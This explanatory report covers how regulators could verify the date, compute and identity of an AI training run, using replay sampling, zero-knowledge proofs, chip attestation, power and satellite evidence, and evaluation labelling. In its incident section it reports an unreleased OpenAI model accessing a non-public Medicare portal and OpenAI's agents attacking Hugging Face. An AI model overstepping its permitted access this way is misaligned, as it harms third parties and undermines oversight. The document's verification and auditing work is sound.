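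Liu and Sharma's software sends the full training record to an outside server during the run instead of storing it, because the record is large. They added this feature for convenience, but it is the most useful one for dating a run. If a regulator ran that server, the times at which it received the data would date every stage of the run without relying on the developer's clock.

The first record also contains a timestamp and the one-time number, but software on the developer's machine generates that number, so the regulator should send a fresh one of its own to establish an earliest date. The verifier allows one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure, because a dishonest developer could otherwise keep restarting until the random checks missed the fraud. For a run on 10,000 chips, that rule would need some flexibility, since machines crash and engineers go back to earlier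 checkpoints.

A commercial developer may also object to the record of its data, which contains fingerprints of every short stretch of training text. Anyone with a text can use these fingerprints to check whether the model trained on it. This helps researchers who suspect that a model has seen the test questions, but it also helps authors preparing copyright claims.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier do the replays and doesn't rely on software that the trainer can't forge. The system is for scientists who check each other's work. Before training, the scientist posts a plan to a public ledger. The plan covers the dataset, model design, settings and procedure. Failed attempts stay on the ledger, so nobody can post 50 plans and later disclose only the successful one.

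The scientist divides the run into segments (50 updates each in the tests). For each one, the scientist saves the full state at the start, the list of batches and the weights at the end. After each *epoch*, a complete pass through the training data, the scientist combines the hashes of all these files in a Merkle tree and posts the root. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier will rerun. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the others, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the tests.

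If a fraction *s* of the segments is forged and *k* segments are rerun, the chance of catching at least one forgery is again at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, rerunning 10 segments each time.

| Share of the run that was fake | Expected to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
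| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The 49% figure was high mostly by chance. Of the 22 forged runs behind it, 21 passed because the verifier happened to draw only genuine segments at random. The other passed because the forger had computed 35 of the 50 updates in the segment the verifier drew, and the allowance for rounding on that network was loose.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect forgeries from statistics about each update, such as the model's prediction error, without replaying any training. They built the fake runs by copying statistics from genuine training and adding a little noise. None of their detectors was much better than chance at telling these runs from honest ones. A smooth graph of falling error from July 2025 is therefore poor evidence on its own that a run took place.

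The design still has gaps. If the verifier announces its choices one epoch at a time, the scientist can count them and safely fake the rest of the run after the tenth. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that any later segment could still be checked. The protocol also doesn't require the end of one segment to match the start of the next. A dishonest scientist could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another, though comparing the hashes would prevent this.

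Nguyen and colleagues haven't built the system's ledger. They also haven't tested the system against checkpoints forged to survive a replay, like those that Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues designed.

An AI company would also have to commit more often. Large language models may see most of their training text only once, so all the training in the running case could be a single epoch. Under SciCheck's rule, the developer would post one root on the last day, which would show very little about when the earlier training happened. The developer could solve this by posting a root every hour.

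### How many segments to rerun

Suppose the developer divides its run into 1,000 segments, each about 34 minutes of work for 10,000 chips. It has forged 10 of them, and the verifier reruns 50 different segments at random. The verifier catches nothing if all 10 forged segments are among the 950 it leaves alone. The probability is:

950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.597

The developer therefore escapes detection about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching at least one forged segment, the verifier must rerun 258 segments. The simpler formula gives 299 because it allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice.

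| Segments rerun | Chance of catching the forgery | Time on 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 6 hours |
| 50 | 40% | 28 hours |
| 100 | 65% | 2.4 days |
| 258 | 95% | 6 days |

Few regulators could borrow 10,000 chips for six days, but shorter segments reduce the computation needed for the check. If the developer divides the run into 100,000 segments of about 20 seconds and has forged 1% of them, 299 replays still give a 95% chance of detection and take only 1.7 hours on 10,000 chips, or a week on 100 chips. The developer would have to save 840 gigabytes every 20 seconds, or 84 petabytes over the whole run, though it could delete most of this after each random draw.

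The verifier needs far fewer checks to catch a developer that never did the run, because such a developer has to forge nearly everything. If half of the segments are fake and a replay exposes any fake one, five random replays catch the fraud 97% of the time. The large numbers in the table are for a developer that did most of the training and altered a little, perhaps to hide a forbidden dataset or plant a secret behaviour. A handful of replays would be strong evidence that the developer trained this model in July, provided that the timestamps are genuine and forged segments fail when replayed.

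### Why zero-knowledge proofs are still slow

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the verifier check the training without rerunning it. The developer's computer produces a short mathematical proof that a specified calculation gave a certain result. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less without learning any of the secret inputs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes what such a proof can guarantee. If the developer used a forbidden text, skipped or reordered an update, or changed a setting, the proof would almost certainly fail. The proof hides the training examples and intermediate calculations but not the training method, because, as Balan and colleagues point out, the public checking procedure essentially contains it. Many companies consider that method a trade secret.

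*zkDL* (2023) describes its system as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma say it takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and consider most such methods too slow to be practical. Proofs for larger models have since become possible, mainly for fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the rest of the weights alone. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that proving one such step takes two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

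Much of the delay comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while the proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. Until very recently, provers did not use the fastest circuits on these chips.

The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and these values take up far more space than the model. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so it must work through one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte chip. It then has to commit to all this data and move it in and out of the chip's memory. In one example that Xia and colleagues cite, committing to about 1.1 gigabytes and proving it took nearly eight minutes on a fast server processor.

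If proving the full training run in the running example also took 1,000 times as long as the training, the same 10,000 chips would need about 65 years. In June 2026, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could work at the largest scale. Liu and Sharma classify their proposal as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

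A more limited proof may be useful sooner. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a committed checkpoint performs on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input, proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show how the model was trained, but it could answer the objection that an ordinary timestamped hash may belong to a file of random numbers, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over its weights. The developer would need to make a suitable commitment in July, alongside the usual SHA-256 hash.

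A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't show when a training run took place. A developer could generate one in October 2026 about a run from any earlier month, so the developer would still need timestamps from the time of the run.

### From the tests to the running case

The model in the running case has 35 times as many parameters as the largest model in the Training Witnesses tests, and about 140,000 times as many as the largest in SciCheck's. The run behind the Training Witnesses cost figures took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, calculated at six operations per parameter per token. Training the model in the running case took more than eight million times as much computation.

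Nobody knows whether the overhead would stay below 19% on 10,000 chips. At exactly 19%, the run would have taken 28 days, so the developer would have had to start by 2 July to finish on 30 July. SciCheck's full procedure would not be feasible, because the verifier first trains a complete model of its own for comparison. In the tests, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining. A regulator could skip the comparison run and do only the replays, but SciCheck uses that run to set the allowance for rounding. The regulator would need another way to set the allowance, because its chips would probably add numbers in a different order from the developer's 10,000 and so round differently.

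The developer could not have used either system in July 2025, since both appeared more than a year later. The developer may still have a few full checkpoints that it kept in case of a crash, and a log of the model's prediction error for each update. A verifier could start from one of those checkpoints, rerun 100 updates with the recorded batches, and compare the errors with those in the log. At the speed assumed here, the rerun would take about four hours on 100 chips.

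Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar comparison as an addition to SciCheck. It is easy to invent a plausible series of errors, but very hard to guess, to several decimal places, the errors that this checkpoint produces on these batches. If the developer's engineers had used an outside service to plot the errors in July 2025, that service's copy of the log would connect a dated record to this training run.

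## Evidence that a developer had the compute

To show whose chips did the training, the developer needs evidence about the chips themselves. The companies that sell, ship, house and power them keep their own records.

The developer in the running case might have owned its 10,000 chips, rented them, or had them installed and running, and evidence for one may prove nothing about the others. Chips can sit in crates for months while their owner waits for a building with enough electricity. A developer can also sell its chips to a finance company and rent them back, so that it keeps running chips it no longer owns.

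### Papers, invoices and meters

| Claim | Record | What it dates | Who else has a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owned the chips | Purchase order and invoice | The sale, often months before delivery | The seller, the bank, the auditor |
| Owned the chips | Delivery note listing serial numbers | The arrival of particular chips | The carrier, the server maker |
| Owned the chips | Customs filing | The shipment's entry into the country | The customs authority, the customs broker |
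| Rented the chips | Contract and cloud invoices | The period the developer reserved or paid for | The cloud provider |
| Had them running | Job log | The start and end of each training job | The cloud provider, if it runs the scheduling software |
| Had them running | Meter readings | A rise in power use | The electricity supplier, the landlord |

A purchase order is the weakest of these, because it shows only what the developer intended to buy. A delivery note with serial numbers is much stronger, because an inspector who visits in October 2026 can compare those numbers with the chips in the racks and ask the server maker whether it shipped those chips to that address. Shavit proposes serial number checks for a related purpose, to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly resold a chip.

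Customs filings usually describe a shipment by type and value, so they may not identify individual chips. But the developer can't edit the customs authority's copy, and US importers must keep their own customs records for five years. If the developer borrowed money against the chips, a US lender will normally have filed a public notice with a state office, which records when it received the notice. The notice may cover equipment that hadn't arrived yet, so it supports the delivery papers but can't replace them.

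For rented chips, the provider's records are better evidence than the contract. A contract signed in May may promise 10,000 chips from July, but the provider may deliver them late. An invoice for reserved chips shows only that the developer could have used them, because providers usually charge for a reservation whether or not the customer runs anything. Usage records show whether the developer actually ran anything on the chips. A provider may own shares in the developer, so a regulator shouldn't assume the provider is neutral.

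A *job log* comes from the scheduling software that assigns work to the chips. It lists when each job started, how many machines it used and why it stopped. A developer that runs this software can rewrite the log. However, a month of real training on 10,000 chips leaves a record of failed chips and restarted jobs. When the developer returns a failed chip under warranty, the manufacturer gets a dated record of its serial number, so a forger would have to make the invented log agree with those returns.

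### What the chips' start date rules out

The time a training run needs is:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The earlier estimate of just under 24 days assumed 50% utilisation, and large runs often achieve less. At 40%, 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. To finish on 30 July, the run must have started by about 1 July.

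Other assumptions give quite different dates. The table shows how long the run would take, with the latest possible start in brackets.

| Chips | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 49 days (11 June) | 37 days (23 June) | 29 days (1 July) |
| 10,000 | 39 days (21 June) | 29 days (1 July) | 24 days (6 July) |
| 20,000 | 20 days (10 July) | 15 days (15 July) | 12 days (18 July) |

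An error of 30% in the FLOP figure, which the European Commission tolerates, would put the 29 days anywhere between about 21 and 38.

The peak speed depends on how many bits the chips use for each number, and the figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. According to the research institute Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centres, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is twice as high. At 40% of that peak, the run would take 15 days instead of 29. A regulator should therefore ask for the number format before relying on any of these dates.

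With so many uncertain inputs, the regulator would do better to start from the delivery date and calculate the utilisation the developer must have achieved. If the 10,000 chips began running on 10 July, the developer would have needed 59% of their 16-bit peak to finish in the 20 days to 30 July, which is high enough for the regulator to ask for detailed logs. Even at 100%, which no real run reaches, the chips need almost 12 days with 16-bit numbers and 6 with 8-bit numbers. Chips that started after 24 July can't have trained this model by 30 July under any of these assumptions.

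Deliveries often come in stages. Suppose 4,000 chips started on 10 June and the other 6,000 on 10 July. By 30 July the first group could have supplied 200,000 chip-days and the second 120,000, for a total of 320,000. At 40% utilisation the run needs about 295,000, so the claim is possible only if the developer kept nearly all the chips on this run and added the later ones as soon as they arrived.

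The calculation covers only these chips. The developer might have used others as well, or received the weights from somebody else.

### The electricity bills in COPA v Wright

In *COPA v Wright* (2024), the High Court judge also tested a claim about past computing power. Wright said that he launched Bitcoin in 2009 with 69 computers in two homes in Australia, at Lisarow and Bagnoo. He put the electricity cost at 11,000 Australian dollars a month.

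Computers that "mine" Bitcoin compete to find a hash below a target value. As more computing power joins, the software lowers the target, which makes the search more difficult and keeps new blocks appearing at a steady rate. The blockchain keeps a public record of this difficulty, so anyone can work out roughly how much computing power the whole network had in early 2009. Professor Meiklejohn, an expert witness, testified that Wright's 69 computers would have pushed the difficulty well above the recorded level. Wright's expert questioned this at first but couldn't sustain the criticism once he saw the underlying data.

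Wright then changed his account. He said the machines had spent most of their time checking the signatures on transactions, and had also run a test network and a "Timecoin server". But the 32,489 blocks created by the end of 2009 contained only 219 transactions with signatures to check. The test network didn't exist until July 2010, and the judge thought Timecoin was a recent invention.

Electricity bills that Wright had submitted years earlier with his 2008–09 tax return also contradicted his claim. The Lisarow bills came to about AU$1,700 for six months, and the Bagnoo bill was under AU$500 for about three. Together the two homes used less than AU$500 of electricity a month, under a twentieth of what he claimed.

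Wright replied that the computers at Lisarow had a separate supply, which the electricity company billed to his firm Information Defense. He had no documents to support this. The firm was not registered until 29 January 2009, so it can't have paid for the electricity before then, yet the earlier bills were just as low. His sister remembered the computers being in a spare bedroom or living area. The judge found that Wright had invented the expense to justify his boast about the 69 computers, and added that the real inventor of Bitcoin would have known that "a desktop or two" was enough.

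AI training leaves no public trace like Bitcoin's difficulty, so no public ledger would show whether the developer in the running case trained on 10,000 chips or 1,000. A regulator can still use electricity consumption as evidence. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment in a data centre. By that method, 10,000 chips need about 14.5 megawatts, or around 10 gigawatt-hours over 29 days, excluding cooling.

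If the supplier's meter shows that the site used 2 gigawatt-hours in July, the chips there can't have done the training as described. A reading of 12 gigawatt-hours fits the claim, but the chips may have been used that month to answer customers' questions or train a different model. The regulator should also ask for every account at the address, because the developer could otherwise explain a low reading by claiming there was a second meter, as Wright did.

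### Estimates from satellite images

A regulator without access to the meter can estimate a site's power use from above. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and large AI data centres usually have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI identifies the type of unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. It then works backwards:

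computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = computing power supply ÷ (power per chip × overheads for servers and other equipment)

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one building in Google's Omaha data centre and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. An estimate based on the cooling-water flow stated in a permit was almost exactly the same.

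Other results are less precise. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted the model using the same data. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

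For a site with 10,000 H100s, that factor alone gives a range of about 7,100 to 14,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, the training run would take 41 days with the lower number and 21 days with the higher one. The analyst also has to know which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner had bought by then, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

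Misidentifying the cooling equipment can be a much more serious mistake. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Satellite images help date a site's construction because the satellite's operator records when it took each one, and the developer can't change the archive. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution images to see when builders clear the land and put up the roof, and buys sharper ones to examine the cooling. It sometimes adds thermal images from drones, which help show when a site starts operating. If an image from 15 July 2025 shows a building without a roof, the developer can't have been training there on 1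 July. Finished cooling units are much weaker evidence that the developer had compute there, because the halls below them may still be empty.

The database behind these estimates contains Epoch AI's dated records of construction, power and chip numbers for each site. It covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Many of the missing sites are smaller than 100 megawatts. A site for the running case would need about 20 megawatts including cooling, so it could easily be missing from the database.

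An image also can't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists Google as the owner of a site with the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative". If a developer rents 10,000 chips at such a site, only the landlord's records can show which part of the site it uses and from what date.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. Its author contributed to the same Epoch AI project, so the study doesn't independently confirm the method.

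### Signed replies from chips

Serial numbers and invoices show that chips changed hands. *Hardware attestation* lets a chip provide evidence of its own identity. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and vouches for the matching public key with a certificate.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random value, so that an old reply won't do.
3. The chip signs a reply that contains the random value, the chip's identity and hashes of the system software it is running.
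4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

The hashes are useful only if the chip measures its software accurately. *Secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, is supposed to ensure this. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the companies that have built or announced chips with such features.

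A correct reply shows that a genuine chip was running certain software just after the verifier sent the random value, but not what the chip was doing a month earlier. In the running example, someone would have had to send the random value in July 2025, collect the 10,000 replies and have them timestamped, which a Merkle tree would make easy. The developer would need replies from the start of July as well as from 30 July, because chips present on 30 July may have arrived the day before.

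The replies also don't show where the chips are or who controls them. A partner could connect its own 10,000 chips and use them to produce the developer's replies. Each chip has a different key, so the developer can't count one chip twice, but two developers could present the same rented chips to two regulators. The regulators would notice only if they compared the lists of chip identities. The cloud provider could tell them which customer had the chips at the time.

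Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can imitate the chip in software, and a developer has as much time as it wants to attack chips in its own building. Baker and colleagues say that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a highly certified security component. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Timestamps give old replies some protection, because someone who extracts the keys in 2026 still can't produce a reply with a genuine timestamp from July 2025.

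Attestation can also connect a chip's work to a particular model. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a system that uses the Trusted Platform Module in a server. The module first measures the server's software, from the firmware upwards. It then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights in a certificate, which is also meant to show how much compute the training used. A timestamped certificate of this kind from 30 July would cover both the chips and the checkpoint.

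Aguirre and Millet call such certificates "irrefutable proof", which seems too strong given what happened to Intel's module. They acknowledge that nobody had audited their system or tested how well it resists attack. The system worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, so it could not have certified a run on 24 trillion tokens.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

In 2023, Shavit proposed that chips collect evidence of training while it happens. At random moments, software built into each chip would briefly pause the chip and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The chip would hash the copy and keep the hash where only that software could write. The moments have to be random because the developer could otherwise load harmless weights just before each copy was made.

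An inspector would later choose some chips by serial number, read their hashes and look for physical tampering. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights and passes a partial replay. Physical inspection is central to the scheme because Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

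The scheme needs few snapshots. It assumes that each chip takes one every ten days on average. In the running example, 10,000 chips would produce about 29,000 snapshots during the run, and a randomly chosen chip would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Checking two chips would raise the chance of finding one to 99.7%.

The inspector needs a bigger sample if the developer has many chips and used only some of them. Shavit calculates that a regulator would have to inspect about 770 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. That figure applies only to runs at least twice the legal threshold, because a snapshot from early in a forbidden run could also come from a smaller, permitted one. Governments would need about 232 inspectors to watch ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of this size, slightly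 fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

A hash stored on a chip doesn't have a reliable date by itself. In another version of the scheme, the chip signs each hash, sends it to a server that the regulator trusts, and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. The server's record would show when the chip had those weights in memory. A few dozen such records from July 2025 would resolve most of the running case, because they would link the developer's chips to its model and the date.

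One difficulty with the scheme is that the chip must find the weights in its memory, and different training programs store them in different places. Companies also use AI chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The manufacturer would also have to prevent owners from reinstalling older software that takes no snapshots.

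### Declared and undeclared compute

Two years later, Baker and colleagues studied the same problem for treaties between states. Their RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

The study separates checking the compute use that a developer declares from finding the use it doesn't declare, and divides each task in two.

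| Task | What it would mean in the running case |
| --- | --- |
| Check that declared uses are accurate | The July run really produced the final checkpoint |
| Check that declared uses follow the rules | The checkpoint passes whatever tests the law requires |
| Look for undeclared uses of known chips | The 10,000 chips did not also train a second model |
| Look for undeclared chips | The developer had no other large group of chips |

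Baker and colleagues doubt that security features inside AI chips can do all this soon. The companies that design the chips put speed first, the regulator may not trust whoever made them, and replacing flawed chips could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose separate devices that data centres could attach to existing chips. *Network taps* would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, while sensors would measure things like power and temperature. Other computers, which both sides trust, would compare these records with the developer's account and repeat parts of the training.

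Power sensors could expose a second training run if the declared run seems unusually slow for the number of chips, if the chips use more electricity than the run needs, or if the pattern of their power use doesn't match the declared work. But the measurements have a margin of error, which covers more compute at a larger company. A developer with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days. A 5% error is 450,000 chip-days, more than enough to hide the whole run in the running case. Baker and colleagues think that keeping errors small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

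It is even harder to prove that a developer had hidden chips, because the regulator has nothing to attach a sensor to and no statement to test about which chips the developer had and when. The chips may also be spread over many buildings.

One approach is to track chips from the factory. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Governments could count the chips as they leave these plants and keep a directory of their owners. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout each chip's life, but they expect trouble with chips bought before such a system existed.

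The directory would have to be extremely accurate. Baker and colleagues cite a forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a directory covered 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 15,000 to 20,000 chips, which is more than the developer in the running case needed.

The manufacturer could also build chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless a regulator regularly confirms that their owner is following the rules. A hidden data centre using such chips would soon be useless. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controls the confirmations could abuse them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any decision to disable chips. These restrictions would not affect chips already in use.

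A cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole system by its weakest part. This matters in the running case if the developer denies having had enough compute for a second model by 30 July 2025. Nobody can install sensors retroactively, but the regulator can ask cloud providers for the developer's accounts, compare the developer's payments with the chips it has declared, and search satellite archives for sites it may have used. The regulator can also talk to staff, since large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people. A secret run may need only a small, loyal group, but its payments still have to go through somebody's accounts, and a former engineer may remember a data centre that is missing from the developer's list.

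## Standards for reporting and pre-deployment evaluation claims

Suppose the developer in the running case has outside experts test its 30 July checkpoint in August 2025, then compresses the checkpoint and releases the result on 10 September. Its announcement, "We tested this model before release," contains at least five claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

| Part of the claim | How it could be false or misleading | What would prove it |
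| --- | --- | --- |
| Which checkpoint | The testers had one from 20 July | The checkpoint's hash, sent to the testers before they began |
| With which safeguards | The tested version had filters that the public version lacks | A dated record of the filters, settings and hidden instructions |
| Tested by whom | The "outside experts" were paid contractors | The testers' names, and who paid them |
| When | The tests began in August but ended after the release | The testers' own logs |
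| Whether the public got the same model | Compression changed the model's behaviour | A record of the conversion, and some of the same tests on the public version |

The safeguards need their own proof because a model with the same weights can behave quite differently in two products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this problem *configuration drift*, in which the company keeps the checkpoint but adds a tool, relaxes a filter or changes the model's instructions, and the earlier test results no longer apply.

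Testers may also want a version without safeguards, to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. The tested version then differs from the public one on purpose, so testers should state the setup beside every result.

An evaluator usually reaches the model through an API and sees only a name, behind which the developer can run any model it likes. The two sides can connect the name to a file like this:

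1. Before the tests, the developer gives the evaluator the checkpoint's hash and a list of the safeguards, and gets both timestamped.
2. The evaluator sends some randomly chosen prompts and saves the answers, with the token probabilities if the API supplies them.
3. The evaluator records the dates, settings and number of attempts in its own files and gets those timestamped too.
4. After the release, it sends the same prompts to the public version and compares the answers.

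The developer could still cheat by giving the evaluator the hash of one model and access to another. To rule this out, a neutral expert has to run the hashed weights on the saved prompts. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the expert, but when Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had built a system that connected such proofs all the way from the training data to the public service.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

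The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. AISI had both checkpoints attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first checkpoint had never done. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of AI capabilities.

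Ten attempts is a small sample. If the checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts on "The Last Ones" succeeded, the newer checkpoint would get at least six of the nine successes by luck about 18% of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes it more likely that the checkpoints really differ in capability.

Different checkpoints shared the name Mythos, which caused confusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint, and some people concluded that the models were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that they were partly right, because some of the benchmark results came from an "early" internal version that was very close to GPT-5.5. Participants in Project Glasswing received a much stronger version from April.

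Epoch AI implies that this stronger version was the newer checkpoint in AISI's tests. If so, AISI's published pre-deployment results came from a weaker model than the one the participants received. AISI itself pointed out the change of checkpoint in May, so it wasn't concealed. But a company could truthfully say that a government institute had tested "Mythos Preview" before deployment, and readers would probably assume that the April results were for the deployed model.

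Both posts give the number of attempts and the token limits, but neither gives an identifier for the checkpoint or the dates of the tests. The token limit matters because a model succeeds more often when it has more tokens for reasoning and retrying. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks but only 2.5 million on its shorter tasks, and says results under the lower limit understate what models can do.

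A useful label would fit on one line, such as this one for the running case: "checkpoint 9c41…, saved 30 July 2025; filters off; tested 4–15 August; ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each". Anyone who later tested another version would see that its hash was different.

### The Llama 4 entry on a public leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The entry was a different version, which Meta had customised to produce answers people prefer.

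In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a customised version. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, announced that it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and changed its policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions, and Meta had used the correct name. But Meta hadn't mentioned that the results didn't apply to the model people could download.

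A published hash might have helped, though a timestamp wouldn't have, since nobody disputed the date. The released model's weights were public, so anyone could have calculated their hash and compared it with one that Meta had declared for its leaderboard entry. A mismatch could have come from a file conversion alone, but Meta would have had to explain it.

### When OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal

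A rule may require a company to report an incident within a certain time after discovering it, but often only the company knows when it discovered the incident.

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it discovered this in August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation after its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more exact chronology, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

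| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could confirm the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia) | The model accessed the portal | OpenAI and the agency, if both kept server logs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI had logged the access internally | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at the agency | Both sides' mail systems |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | The agency |

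OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the access and 29 days after 12 August. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

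Under a hypothetical rule that allowed 72 hours from discovery, OpenAI's report would have been due no later than 15 August. If the 72 hours began only when the company finished investigating, the September email might have been on time. A rule should therefore count the time from when an employee first recognises a likely incident, and let the company correct its report later.

The company may also want to record the discovery late. An independent timestamp on an incident report shows that the company knew by that date, but it may have known earlier. If the company automatically timestamps its entire log of security alerts every day, it can't later remove an alert without leaving a gap. The investigator can look for the first alert about the incident and ask who read it. This still won't catch a company that had the evidence in its logs but never looked at it. OpenAI is now reviewing its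 agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and, according to The Straits Times, would support mandatory reporting.

### What system cards and auditors disclose

Companies usually describe their safety tests in a *system card*, a document they publish with a new model. Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own reports. Brundage and colleagues reviewed these practices as of December 2025 and found public reporting sparse and inconsistent. Some system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and companies sometimes don't name them. Cards often leave out details of the method, so readers may not be able to tell exactly what the evaluators tested.

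Most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. A few had earlier or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence when the evaluators worked and what they published. Each assessment also covered a system at only one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again.

Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of the most advanced AI companies, at four levels of assurance.

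| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What the auditors could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Whether one system has obvious dangers, relying heavily on the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether staff follow the stated safety process |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Whether the company has hidden a major training run |
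| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving them, even about fairly small runs |

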